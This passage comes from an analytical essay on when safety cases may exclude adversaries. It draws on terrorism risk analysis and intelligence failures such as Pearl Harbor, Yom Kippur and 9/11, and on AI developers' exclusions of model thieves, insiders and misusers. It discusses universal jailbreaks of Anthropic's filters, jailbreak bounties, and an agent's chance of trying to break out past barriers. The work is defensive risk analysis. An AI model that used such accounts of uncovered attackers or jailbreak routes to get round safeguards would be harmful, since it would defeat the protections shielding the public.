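The error is worse when the planner considers whether to defend B as well. Suppose a second defence would cut the chance of success on B to 0.1. Because attackers now use B, this defence would save 0.1*H* per attack. A planner who still rated B at 5% would calculate a saving of 0.005*H*, a twentieth of the true figure, and would wrongly omit any defence of B that cost between those two amounts.

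The planner was right to leave B undefended before defending A, since nobody was using B. So an exclusion can be correct at first and become wrong because the developer improved another defence.

Part of the money spent defending against A was also wasted. Attackers abandon A once its chance of success falls below 0.2, so lowering that chance further achieves nothing while B remains open.

A better calculation replaces *s*₀ − *s*₁ with the fall in the chance of success on the attacker's best available route. For the defence of A, that fall is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, instead of 0.4. The number of attempts may also change, because some attackers will give up if every route looks poor, and others may appear if a defence is removed. If *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of an attempt without and with the defence, the defence's benefit becomes *N* × (*p*₀*s*₀ − *p*₁*s*₁) × *H*.

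The example is severe because it assumes that attackers know both success rates and keep attacking as often as before. Real attackers may not know that B is their best remaining option, and some would keep using A out of habit. The planner's estimate would then be more accurate, at least for a while.

### The dispute over attack probabilities

The Heritage Foundation's *Risk Assessment and Risk Management* describes how Michael Chertoff, then secretary of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), based the department's priorities on threat, vulnerability and consequence, but put catastrophic threats first even where the targets were somewhat less vulnerable. Analysts often multiply the three. Threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability the chance that it succeeds, and consequence the resulting loss, so the product is *p* × *s*₀ × *H*.

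Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objects that the formula's terms are ambiguous, that the risks it produces cannot simply be added together, and that it ignores correlations between its terms. Suppose a barrier is down one day in ten, and an attacker can tell when it is down and attacks on exactly those days. The chance of an attack on a given day is 0.1, and the barrier's average chance of letting one through is also 0.1. Multiplying them gives 0.01, but the true chance of a successful attack is 0.1. Cox recommends instead predicting the attacker's best response to each possible defence and choosing a defence accordingly.

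The most prominent dispute concerned bioterrorism. In 2006 DHS assessed the risk from 28 biological agents by asking experts for the probability of each step in an attack, including the terrorists' own choices. A committee of the National Research Council (2008), which advises the US government on science, reviewed this work in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* and concluded that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It advised against basing decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its deficiencies.

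The analyst produces that output by describing what the attackers want and what resources they have, then working out what they would do. In one of the committee's suggested models, the defender first chooses investments too large to hide. The attacker sees them and picks the attack with the highest expected damage. The defender then limits the damage with what it has already bought.

DHS (2008) replied to a draft of the review that its experts had discussed terrorists' aims and decisions before giving their probabilities, so the probabilities already accounted for the adversary's intelligence. It noted that one committee member had accepted that this was possible. It also objected that the committee's models assumed an attacker who always knew which choices would do the most damage, when even the US government could not always predict that. DHS said a realistic model would need data on how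 terrorists perceived the consequences, and that no such data existed.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that an estimate of what an attacker will do can defeat itself if the attacker learns of it. Suppose experts rank five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who sees the list might choose the third, because the defender will be ready for the top two and the bottom two are probably too difficult. Whichever attack the experts ranked most likely would then not happen.

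Keeping the estimate secret would not solve the problem, because attackers may know other things that the experts don't. Brown and Cox give an invented set of records in which one type of attack succeeded 46% of the time and another only 11%. Skilled attackers had nearly always used the first type, while unskilled ones had mostly used the second. In both groups, the second type was about twice as likely to succeed. Most planners would strengthen the defences against the first type because it had succeeded more often overall. If that drove attackers to the second type, their success rate would roughly double. A developer who estimates *s*₀ from past attempts without asking who made them could make the same mistake.

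Barry Ezell, who had defended the DHS approach, answered that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have. They added that a toy example is enough to refute a general claim. They are right, but a toy example doesn't show how often the formula misleads in practice.

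Each side of the debate was small. Brown and Cox both sat on the National Research Council's committee, so their articles are not independent support for its conclusions. On the other side, Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt were the two signatories of the letter summarising expert opinion that DHS commissioned for its reply, and they later wrote together in defence of the method.

The critics seem to be right about how attackers choose routes. A planner who asks experts how likely attackers are to use route B, and treats the answer as fixed, will make the mistake in the two-route example. But the critics' models are less help in judging whether anyone will attack at all. The committee recommended removing the step that estimated how often terrorist groups would start an attack, and its three-stage model divides a budget that is already set. The model can show which defence is the best use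 of that money, but not whether that defence is worth its cost. Mueller and Stewart address that second question, which requires an estimate of how likely an attack is.

A developer can combine the two by estimating the chance that an adversary will attempt an attack, then assuming that any who do will take the best route available. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) takes a related middle course, keeping attack likelihoods but letting them change with spending on security.

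### When the likelihood is only a range

Often nobody can give a single figure for *p*. Suppose the developer's experts put an agent's chance of trying to break out at between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 per run. The second barrier, which costs $200,000, would then prevent between $5,000 and $5 million of expected harm a month.

If the whole range were below 1 in 25,000, the developer could omit the barrier without settling on a figure. But the range extends well above that, so the developer needs the average likelihood to apply the omission rule, and the average depends mostly on the highest values. If the experts think every order of magnitude in the range is equally likely, the average is about 1 in 7,000 and the barrier is worth more than three times its cost. Using the middle of the range instead, which is about 1 in 32,000 when counted in orders of magnitude, would wrongly justify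 leaving the barrier out.

Brown and Cox doubt that defenders can always find good grounds for such weights. They recommend listing every set of attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, finding each decision's worst expected loss across those sets, and choosing the decision whose worst expected loss is smallest. For the second barrier, this means using an attack probability of 1 in 1,000, so the developer should build it.

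They illustrate the idea with an attacker who can afford one of two attacks. The easier has a 60% chance of success and the harder a 30% chance, and success would kill a million people if the defender had prepared for neither. The defender can prepare heavily for one attack, cutting the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly for both, cutting them to 200,000. An analyst who looked only at the odds would expect the easier attack and prepare for that alone. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether an attack would work. Their figures lead to these expected deaths:

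| What the attacker can find out in advance | Prepare for the easier attack only | Prepare lightly for both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether the easier attack would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

(In the last row, an attacker who learns that both would work chooses the harder one.) Preparing for both is the cautious choice, because its worst result is 144,000 deaths instead of 342,000. But if the attacker can't find out anything useful, preparing for both adds 60,000 expected deaths. A defender with good reason to believe the attacker can't should take those extra deaths into account.

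The cautious method also lets one nervous expert set the top of the range at 1 in 100 and so force the developer to build the barrier, however many colleagues disagree. A safety case that uses a range should therefore explain its upper end with particular care.

More research might narrow the range, but Brown and Cox note that information has no value if it cannot change the decision. For the second barrier, research is useful only if it could bring the average below 1 in 25,000, or the upper end if the developer is cautious. Clean test runs might do that if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

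### When the harm is enormous

If a breakout could cause a catastrophe valued at $10 trillion instead of $50 million, the break-even likelihood for the second barrier would fall to 1 in 5 billion. At 10,000 runs a month, the developer would need about 42,000 years to complete that many runs, so it could never establish a likelihood that low by watching its agents. Even a barrier 10,000 times less effective would have a break-even likelihood of 1 in 500,000. If the harm were infinite, every defence with any effect would be worth its price as long as *p* was above zero, so the rule would not help the developer choose between defences.

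One response is to stop estimating *p* and plan for the worst attack an adversary could carry out. The National Research Council's committee acknowledged that its three-stage model was very conservative, because the defender must protect against the worst possible attacks, "but that is what good management does." The argument for this approach is most persuasive when the harm is irreversible and no evidence could establish that an attempt is unlikely enough. An adversary who looks for the weakest point also makes the worst case more likely than it would be by chance.

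*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written entirely by members of the committee, supports this with the example of the September 2001 attacks. Experts using the DHS method beforehand would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as the target and to aircraft as the weapon, so the resulting risk would have looked insignificant. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the probability of that exact plan may have been tiny. The mistake would have been to dismiss each specific plan without adding up their probabilities, like the developer with five separate exclusions.

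Critics of worst-case planning object that it has no stopping point, since a planner can always imagine something worse. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, accuse officials of "probability neglect" for concentrating on worst cases, and would rather treat terrorism much like other hazards to human life. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes a senior American intelligence official who warned in 2006 that considering only technology, and not the intentions and capabilities of real adversaries, leads people to imagine "nightmare scenarios that are not grounded in reality". Money spent on those scenarios is not available for more probable ones.

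Worst-case planners also exclude some attacks. The committee's model limits the attacker's money and technology, and the attacker can choose only from a list of attacks the analyst wrote. The planner no longer has to judge what adversaries want, but still has to judge what they can do. That is an improvement where someone can test capability, as developers can with their own models. But any attack missing from the list still gets no defence.

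Worst-case planning is therefore better justified for choosing among defences than for deciding how much to spend on them. A developer can rank defences that would prevent the same catastrophe by calculating *N* × *p* × (*s*₀ − *s*₁) / *C* for each. *H* is the same for all of them and can be left out, so even an infinite harm does not change the ranking. If they all guard against the same adversary on the same runs, *N* and *p* can be left out too, and the developer needs to know only how much each defence lowers the chance of success for its cost. The ranking does not determine how many of the defences the developer should adopt, or whether it should run the tests at all.

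## Judging what human adversaries intend, and how such judgements have failed

A developer can calculate how unlikely an attempt must be to justify omitting a defence, but somebody has to judge whether attempts are that unlikely. With human attackers, this means judging what they want. Governments have long made such judgements about foreign armies and terrorists, and official inquiries have examined some of the worst mistakes in detail.

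### Capabilities or intentions

Some military planners argue that a country should prepare for whatever its rivals could do, regardless of what they seem to want, partly because intentions are easy to hide. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Two days earlier, at least 93% of Egypt's officers did not know that an attack was coming, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. A spy could have counted Egypt's tanks, but almost none of its officers could have told him about the attack.

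Intentions can change faster than a country can build defences. A coup or an election may reverse a government's aims within days, while equipping an air force takes years.

Other planners reply that preparing for every capability would cost an unlimited amount. *Disarmament and Rearmament*, a chapter of Britain's official history of the Second World War, provides a good example. In 1931 the British General Staff regarded France as Europe's dominant power and thought its armaments excessive. By the end of 1933 Hitler had taken power and Germany had left the League of Nations, and observers in Britain began to see France as a neighbour that might need help. French military strength had changed far less than British opinion of France. A planner who looked only at capabilities would have kept preparing for war with France and paid less attention to Germany, whose forces were still weak.

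In a 1958 article, *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma*, the political scientist J. David Singer proposed that the threat a government perceives is its estimate of a rival's capability multiplied by its estimate of the rival's intent. If either estimate is zero, the government sees no threat. Britain, for example, does not feel threatened by American aircraft carriers because it sees no intent to use them against it.

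Singer's formula describes the threat a government perceives, which may differ greatly from the actual danger. If analysts put the chance that a neighbour means to attack at 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 2, then even if they have counted the neighbour's tanks correctly, their estimate of the threat will be one-fiftieth of what it should be.

Estimates of capability and intent also affect each other. Singer was writing about arms races, in which each government infers hostile intent from the other's weapons and buys more of its own. Keren Yarhi-Milo studied British judgements of Nazi Germany and American judgements of the Soviet Union, and found that political leaders relied more on personal impressions, while intelligence agencies tended to infer intentions from military capabilities. When an agency does this, its estimate of intent partly repeats its estimate of capability.

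A planner with a limited budget has to choose which capabilities to worry about, so it seems impossible to ignore intent altogether. How far to rely on it depends largely on whether there would be time to restore a missing defence. If that takes a week, the planner needs at least a week's warning that the adversary has changed his mind. So planners who omit a defence because of an adversary's intent are usually also assuming that they will notice a change early enough to respond.

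### Pearl Harbor and the unfamiliar attack

On 27 November 1941, ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the US Navy Department sent its commanders a war warning. It predicted a landing in the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula or possibly Borneo (text reproduced in *Pearl Harbor Warnings*, OLLI at George Mason University). The Navy was right that Japan was about to go to war, and Japan did attack those places, but the warning did not mention Hawaii.

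Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of the attack on Pearl Harbor, *Pearl Harbor*, distinguished signals, which pointed to what Japan was about to do, from noise, meaning irrelevant or misleading information. American officials had plenty of signals, including decoded Japanese messages, but these arrived amid much more noise and were easy to recognise only after the attack.

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the book's foreword, which SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes at length. He blamed planners' habit of confusing the unfamiliar with the improbable. They find a possibility strange because they have not thought about it, and then "what looks strange is thought improbable; what is improbable need not be considered seriously". This reasoning is circular, and an analyst can follow it without ever looking at evidence about the adversary.

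Schelling also pointed out that the attack was a long shot mainly because war with the United States was a long shot for Japan. Once Japan had decided on war, the attack was hardly reckless. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst gives war a 10% chance and an attack on Hawaii a 20% chance if war comes. The overall chance of an attack is then 2%, but it rises to nearly 20% when the analyst concludes that war is imminent. Anyone who had dismissed the attack as too unlikely should have reconsidered it on 27 November.

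The United States had based its fleet in Hawaii partly to deter Japan. Schelling observed that Japan would have called off the attack if the fleet had not been there, so a good deterrent can also be an excellent target. The fleet's presence invited the attack, whereas in the earlier burglar example, removing a defence could invite one.

### Britain's Ten Year Rule

In August 1919 the British Cabinet told the armed forces to assume that the British Empire would not fight a great war in the next ten years, or need an expeditionary force for one. Defence spending fell from £692 million in 1919–20 to £115 million in 1921–22, according to International School History's *The Ten Year Rule*, though much of that fall would have happened anyway because the First World War had ended.

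The instruction remained in force after the government that gave it left office. The prime minister confirmed this in 1923, according to Hansard (1923), the record of parliamentary debates. A year later, another prime minister answered a similar question by saying that his government had "not had occasion specifically to revise that instruction" (Hansard, 1924).

The assumption at first had an end date, because the ten years ran from 1919. In 1928 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Treasury, had it removed. According to the British Cabinet's *The Basis of Service Estimates* (1928), the forces were now to assume that "at any given date there will be no major war for ten years", so the ten-year period restarted each day.

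On paper, the new wording came with better safeguards than most exclusions get. The Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the government on military policy, had to review the assumption by June each year, and its secretary had to remind the prime minister. Any department that thought changed circumstances had made the assumption doubtful had to ask for an earlier review.

In the spring of 1931 Sir George Milne, the head of the army, warned the committee that Italy and the defeated powers of the First World War were forming a bloc to overturn the peace settlement. In June the committee reaffirmed the assumption anyway. The government was in a financial crisis and hoped for an international agreement on disarmament. Japan then invaded Manchuria and attacked Shanghai, and the government gave up the rule in March 1932 at the urging of the military chiefs.

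By then the army could mobilise one infantry division and one cavalry brigade within three weeks, compared with six infantry divisions and a cavalry division in 1914. A modern light cruiser could outrange the guns of every defended port in the Empire. In 1933 the military chiefs reminded the government that cancelling the rule had not corrected these weaknesses.

Britain went to war in September 1939, so the 1919 forecast was correct. The 1928 version was also correct each day until September 1929. The June 1931 review was wrong by less than two years, because war came a little over eight years later. The trouble was that Britain then took so long to rearm. *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, from another volume of the official history, puts spending on equipment and stores at £37 million in the year to March 1934 and only £43 million the year after. It reached £273 million in the year to March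 1939.

The rule is not solely to blame for this, since the government had seven years to rearm after abandoning it. Ministers feared for the economic recovery, and until 1938 they would not let rearmament interfere with normal trade. Some historians also think the rule affected spending in the 1920s less than its reputation suggests. But a government that assumes ten years of peace must be able to rebuild its defences in the time left when it drops that assumption, and the Cabinet's wording did not require anyone to check whether it could.

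### Israel's conception of 1973

Israeli military intelligence had a theory, known as "the conception", that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the main airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only alongside Egypt. Since Egypt lacked the aircraft, military intelligence concluded that neither would attack soon.

Israel relied on reservists to hold off a full invasion, so it needed time to call them up. The head of military intelligence, Eliyahu Zeira, promised that he could always give enough warning to do this in an orderly way. The Agranat Commission (1974), which investigated the war for the Israeli government, found no grounds for such an absolute promise. Because the army trusted the promise completely, the generals had no properly detailed plan for the regular forces alone to stop a simultaneous attack on both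 fronts. This was perhaps the most serious omission, because such a plan would have cost little compared with keeping the reserves mobilised.

Israeli leaders had evidence against the theory well before the war. The Israel State Archives' *December 1972* records a meeting that month at which the chief of staff raised the possibility of a combined Egyptian and Syrian attack, calling it "a low probability, but it is a possibility". The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, also noted that Egypt's anti-aircraft weapons had improved. The improvement mattered because an army that can keep enemy aircraft away with missiles may not need air superiority to cross a canal and dig in, which is roughly what Egypt did.

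More evidence arrived in the last week before the war. The Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* recounts that on 1 and 3 October a lieutenant in Israel's Southern Command gave his superior officer papers describing Egypt's preparations for war. Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that the army reprimanded an intelligence officer for predicting a Syrian attack. On 4 October Ashraf Marwan, an Israeli agent close to the Egyptian president, told his handler that Egypt would use a military exercise as cover for a surprise attack. According to JTA, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, was half asleep when his deputy phoned with the report, and did not take it in.

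Israeli military intelligence took the Egyptian build-up for another exercise and the Syrian one for a defensive measure, although neither country had ever massed such forces at the front. On 5 October 1973 it still rated the probability of war as low, or "lower than low". Its director, Eli Zeira, changed his mind at about 4.30 the next morning and predicted an attack at 18.00. The attack came at 14.00, so Israel had about nine and a half hours to mobilise its reserves.

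Syria attacked on the Golan Heights with 1,400 tanks against Israel's 177, according to the Center for Israel Education (2014). Israel eventually drove back the Syrian and Egyptian armies, but JTA puts the Israeli dead at 2,222.

The Agranat Commission came close to recommending that Israel plan for what its enemies could do rather than what they seemed to intend. It concluded that the chief of staff should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of that week, to keep Israel's forces in proportion to the forces facing them, and a large one by the morning of 5 October, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. It also objected that only one organisation in Israel assessed intelligence, so ministers never received a competing judgement.

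### Hijackers who were expected to bargain

Before September 2001, American officials expected hijackers to want something negotiable, such as money, a flight to Cuba or the release of prisoners. The 9/11 Commission found that the procedures for responding to a hijacking assumed both that there would be time to work through the chain of command and that nobody would use the aircraft as a weapon. Flight crews learned to cooperate with hijackers and get the aircraft safely to the ground.

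This made several defences look unnecessary. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, did not require cockpit doors strong enough to keep an attacker out. Passenger screening also depended on assumptions about motive. A computer program selected three of the five men who hijacked American Airlines Flight 77 for extra scrutiny, and an airline employee selected the other two. According to the 9/11 Commission, the only consequence was that the airline kept their checked bags off the aircraft until they had boarded. This precaution would stop someone who wanted to put a bomb on a flight and stay behind, but it would not stop an attacker who was willing to die.

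In 1999, the FAA's intelligence office considered the possibility of a suicide hijacking and thought it unlikely, because it would give terrorists no chance to negotiate for the release of their imprisoned allies. The FAA therefore excluded suicide hijackers on the basis of a theory about what hijackers wanted. After the September 11 attacks, AVweb's *Operational Mayhem* reported a statement by an FAA spokesperson, Laura Brown, that nobody had contemplated suicide hijackers beforehand, which was not quite right given the 1999 assessment.

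There was evidence that some terrorists wanted to kill many people. In 1994 Algerian hijackers seized an Air France airliner and may have meant to crash it into Paris. An American intelligence estimate of July 1995 warned that the 1993 World Trade Center bombers had meant to kill a lot of people rather than achieve a more traditional political goal. It also named the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation as vulnerable.

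The assumption that hijackers would not deliberately crash an aircraft proved wrong on 11 September 2001, when nearly 3,000 people died. Passengers on the fourth aircraft, United Airlines Flight 93, learned by telephone that hijackers had flown other aircraft into buildings, and they fought back. The aircraft crashed in a field in Pennsylvania instead of reaching Washington. The FAA later required hardened cockpit doors, and nuclear regulators revised their list of the attackers that plants must defend against.

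### Israel's belief that it had deterred Hamas

Fifty years and a day after the 1973 attack, Hamas, which governed Gaza, invaded southern Israel. Its fighters and their allies killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The Israeli army published the findings of its own inquiries in February 2025.

Before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, the Israeli army believed that Hamas was deterred and would rather govern Gaza and improve its economy than fight a large war. The army gave more attention to Iran and to Hezbollah in Lebanon. Along the Gaza border it relied on a fence, sensors and advance warning, with relatively few soldiers. Its worst-case scenario was a limited ground raid crossing at up to eight points, but thousands of attackers came by dozens of routes and overran the division guarding the border.

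The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israeli officials had obtained a Hamas plan for an attack like that of 7 October 2023 more than a year beforehand and had dismissed it as beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023 an intelligence analyst warned that a Hamas training exercise closely resembled the plan, but a senior officer rejected her conclusion as imaginary. The army noticed unusual signs the night before the attack, but officers found less alarming explanations for them.

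This exclusion depended on judgements about both intent and capability, and each made the other seem more convincing. The belief that Hamas did not want a war made its plan look like only an aspiration, and the belief that it could not carry out the plan made its exercises look mostly for show. An analyst who wanted to raise the alarm had to overturn both judgements at once.

Deterrence is an especially awkward reason to exclude an adversary, because it depends on what he thinks he will lose. *Deterrence and Perception*, an essay by the political scientist Robert Jervis, explains that deterrence can fail when the two sides disagree about how much harm a threat would do or how likely it is to be carried out. Occasionally one side welcomes what the other considers a punishment. Israel could observe that Hamas had held back, but a group preparing to attack may also hold back.

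The army did not examine the government's policy towards Gaza, and it may have been biased in investigating itself. But it concluded that its own assumptions were at fault, which makes its findings more credible than if it had cleared itself.

### How one theory survived so many warnings

In both Israeli cases, analysts judged each warning by a theory they already held. Jervis argued in the 1960s that decision-makers tend to fit new information to their existing theories. This is often reasonable, since a good theory should survive a few odd reports, but it becomes dangerous when the theory can explain every report.

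Suppose, for illustration, that analysts start with a 1% chance of war and then see three signs, each ten times as likely before a war as before an exercise. If the signs are independent, together they raise the chance of war to 91% (odds of 1:99 become about 10:1). An analyst who decides, for each sign in turn, that an exercise would have produced it just as easily stays at 1%. Real signs are rarely independent, so the true figure would be lower than 91%, but still far too high to call "lower than low".

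A plan that starts only when the warning is unmistakable may start too late. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war to argue that distinguishing ambiguous from unambiguous warning gives policymakers a false sense of security. Even clear warnings don't always help. Betts (1982), in *Surprise Attack*, notes that Stalin had abundant warning of the German invasion but believed he could prevent it by not taking defensive measures that might look provocative.

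An adversary can also learn the theory and act to confirm it. Egypt had held exercises before, so another exercise looked normal. On Flight 93 the hijackers told the passengers that they were returning to the airport to have their demands met, as passengers of the time would expect. Hamas stayed out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and another Gaza group, in August 2022 and May 2023, and Israeli officials took this as evidence of deterrence. All these attackers could see how the other side behaved, so they didn't need to steal secret documents to learn the theory.

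Evidence of peaceful intent is weak if an adversary could easily produce it while preparing to attack. A military exercise, for example, costs an army little more than it would have spent anyway. If Egypt had dismantled its bridging equipment, that would have been better evidence, because its army could not have crossed the Suez Canal without that equipment.

Nobody had to reconsider either Israeli assumption, or the American one about hijackers, by a fixed date. The British committee did have a date and met on time in 1931, but still gave the wrong answer. The 1928 wording required departments to speak up if circumstances changed, but didn't specify which changes would count, so nobody had to act on Milne's warning.

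### The attacks that never came

These cases don't show how often judgements about intent are wrong, because governments hold inquiries into disasters and rarely examine the judgements that turned out to be right. Suppose officials omit 1,000 defences on the grounds that nobody will attempt the attacks they guard against, and they are right 990 times. The ten failures lead to ten inquiries, and someone who reads only those inquiries will find a failure rate of 100%, when the actual rate is 1%.

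Feared attacks that did not happen are harder to find, but John Mueller, who wrote with Mark Stewart on the cost of homeland security, has collected many of them. American intelligence reports in 2002 put the number of trained al-Qaeda operatives in the United States as high as 5,000. In a secret 2005 report, the FBI acknowledged that it had not identified a single true sleeper cell. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), Mueller also criticised many alarming predictions about nuclear weapons. In one of these, the Harvard scholar Graham Allison wrote in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack on America was more likely than not in the following decade, but none occurred in that time.

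Britain made this kind of mistake too, a few years after abandoning the Ten Year Rule. Officials in the 1930s came to fear that Germany would open a war with a "knock-out blow" from the air. *Disarmament and Rearmament* concludes that this fear owed more to speculation than to evidence of German plans. By 1938 it had helped the air force and, to some extent, the anti-aircraft defences gain priority over the other services for resources. No such blow came in September 1939, but the wrong forecast had still led Britain to buy fighters that it needed in 1940.

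The conception also had successes before it failed. In the spring of 1973, Israel raised its alert because Egypt seemed to be preparing for war. Zeira thought war unlikely and no attack came, which probably made it harder to doubt him in October. Similarly, hijackers seized more than a hundred American aircraft between 1968 and 1972, and nobody was killed in most of those hijackings. Telling crews to cooperate almost certainly saved lives.

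Mueller's examples also have a weakness, because government defences may be the reason some attacks did not happen. The FBI's hunt for sleeper cells, for instance, may have discouraged al-Qaeda from sending any.

Even a low error rate may be too high when the missing defence is as cheap as a stronger cockpit door. But past inquiries do not show how often judgements about intent fail. To find out, an organisation would have to record in advance which adversary behaviours it excludes, then count how many of those exclusions prove right.

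## Exclusions in AI safety cases about thieves, insiders and misusers

AI companies also have to judge the intentions of people they usually know much less about than a government knows about a hostile army. These people include outsiders who might steal a model, employees and contractors who might abuse their access, and customers who might want help to do harm. Much of the public evidence on how companies make these judgements comes from Anthropic, which has published its reasoning and some of its mistakes.

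### Thieves and insiders

RAND, an American research organisation, published the usual scale for thieves in 2024. It sorts those who might steal a model's weights into five classes: (1) amateurs, (2) professionals who take easy opportunities, (3) crime syndicates and insiders, (4) routine operations by leading state cyber agencies, and (5) those agencies' top-priority operations. RAND also described five security levels, each meant to stop the class of attacker with the same number. A developer that aims for level 3 therefore excludes classes 4 and 5, even if it doesn't say so.

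Anthropic protects its stronger models under its ASL-3 standard, which it first applied in May 2025. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), the company judged that this security would make stealing the weights difficult for most attackers, "excluding sophisticated insiders and attackers with nation-state backing". Its second risk report, in August, still excluded state attackers, according to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

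A leading AI model is an obvious target for states, so it would be hard to defend this exclusion by arguing that they are unlikely to try to steal one. A better defence is that a state would gain little from the theft. In thezvi's summary of the August report, Anthropic presumes that AI would not much change what a well-resourced group could do with known chemical or biological weapons, since such a group could already make them. thezvi replies that making a task much easier matters even for people who could already do it.

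That defence also fails for new kinds of weapon, where Anthropic thinks AI could help even a well-resourced group. In February, Anthropic recommended that any developer whose model could "significantly help" such a group create novel weapons have security roughly in line with RAND's level 4, which is meant to stop state agencies. It judged that its own models could not give that much help.

By August, Anthropic had changed the threshold to apply to a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic said its models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Under the February wording, those models might have needed protection from state-backed thieves, whom Anthropic's security does not cover. The new wording is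 more specific and may well be better, but a company needs an unusually good explanation for relaxing the condition on an exclusion just as its models approach that condition.

The argument about states does not apply to insiders. An employee who wanted to make a known weapon would probably lack a state's resources, so a stolen model could help them a lot. A safety case can reasonably exclude such employees only if they are very rare or something else would stop them. Anthropic seems to accept in its current policy that this exclusion should not last. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends ensuring that stolen weights would not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access. Anthropic also plans to log all its critical development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying insider behaviour, though thezvi describes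 the progress so far as marginal.

AI may be making this classification of attackers less useful. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* quotes Anthropic's view that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". If that is right, some criminals in a developer's second class could soon attack like members of the fourth. The developer would then face more attackers of the kind its safety case excludes.

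### What companies promise in their frameworks

Most AI companies state what they will defend against in a safety framework, a policy on how they identify and manage catastrophic risks. Governments increasingly rely on these documents. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to set a security goal in which they name the attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. This helps because readers can more easily see which attackers a developer has left out.

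California's SB-53 law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. This gives developers a reason to write exclusions down, but also to make them broad, because a developer that never promised to stop state-backed thieves does not violate its framework by failing to stop them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' practices on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying their competitors.

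Two of the weakest areas are directly relevant to exclusions. No company scored as much as 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without a stated limit, nobody outside the company can check whether an excluded attacker is unlikely enough. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had yet identified. They mostly worked from fixed categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a company could justify every exclusion in its framework and still overlook an attacker it had never listed.

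Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they warn that written commitments may not match what a company does. The highest-scoring company turned out to have a large gap in its defences at the time.

### Who Anthropic expects to misuse its models

The February report argues in unusual detail that few people will use Claude to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It first divides Anthropic's models into two groups. Anthropic makes an inability argument for the weaker group, claiming that these models would add little catastrophic risk even if a would-be weapon-maker had full access to them.

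Part of the evidence comes from a controlled trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 42%, and those with the stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Every participant in the Opus 4 trial still made errors serious enough to ruin their plan.

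Opus 4's result was 2.53 times the internet-only score, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times for stronger protection. Anthropic applied the stronger protection anyway because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for it. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives similar advice about attackers whose intentions are unknown. That advice seems right here too, because a two-day planning exercise reveals little about how much a model would help someone over several months.

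For the stronger models, Anthropic relies mainly on filters, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

1. The person to worry about is an individual or a member of a small group, with limited money and perhaps an undergraduate science degree.
2. Making a biological weapon is complicated and takes months, so this person would need dozens of answers over weeks or months.
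3. He would therefore need a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) that works on nearly any question in the field and doesn't make the answers worse. Anthropic calls this a highly effective universal jailbreak.
4. A person like this would most likely use a jailbreak that is already public, so Anthropic gives those priority.
5. Such jailbreaks are rare, so the remaining risk is very low.

For the last step, Anthropic had been paying outside hackers up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 took part in a typical month. It also hired firms to search criminal forums. Between May 2025 and February 2026, it learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak against its filters. It admitted that fixing the jailbreaks its own testers found had taken longer than it hoped.

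Anthropic can also use the bounty to gauge criminal demand for jailbreaks. If it finds evidence that a universal jailbreak is worth more to criminals than the bounty, it will treat this as a sign that the bounty may not be working. Although a jailbreak's price doesn't show why someone wants it, it can show how much they want it, and it is one of the few measures of intent available from a market.

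Anthropic lists seven other ways a weapon-maker might get lasting help from Claude. It considers the six described below less likely than a public jailbreak. It withheld the other one from the public version, so outside readers cannot judge whether Anthropic was right to set it aside.

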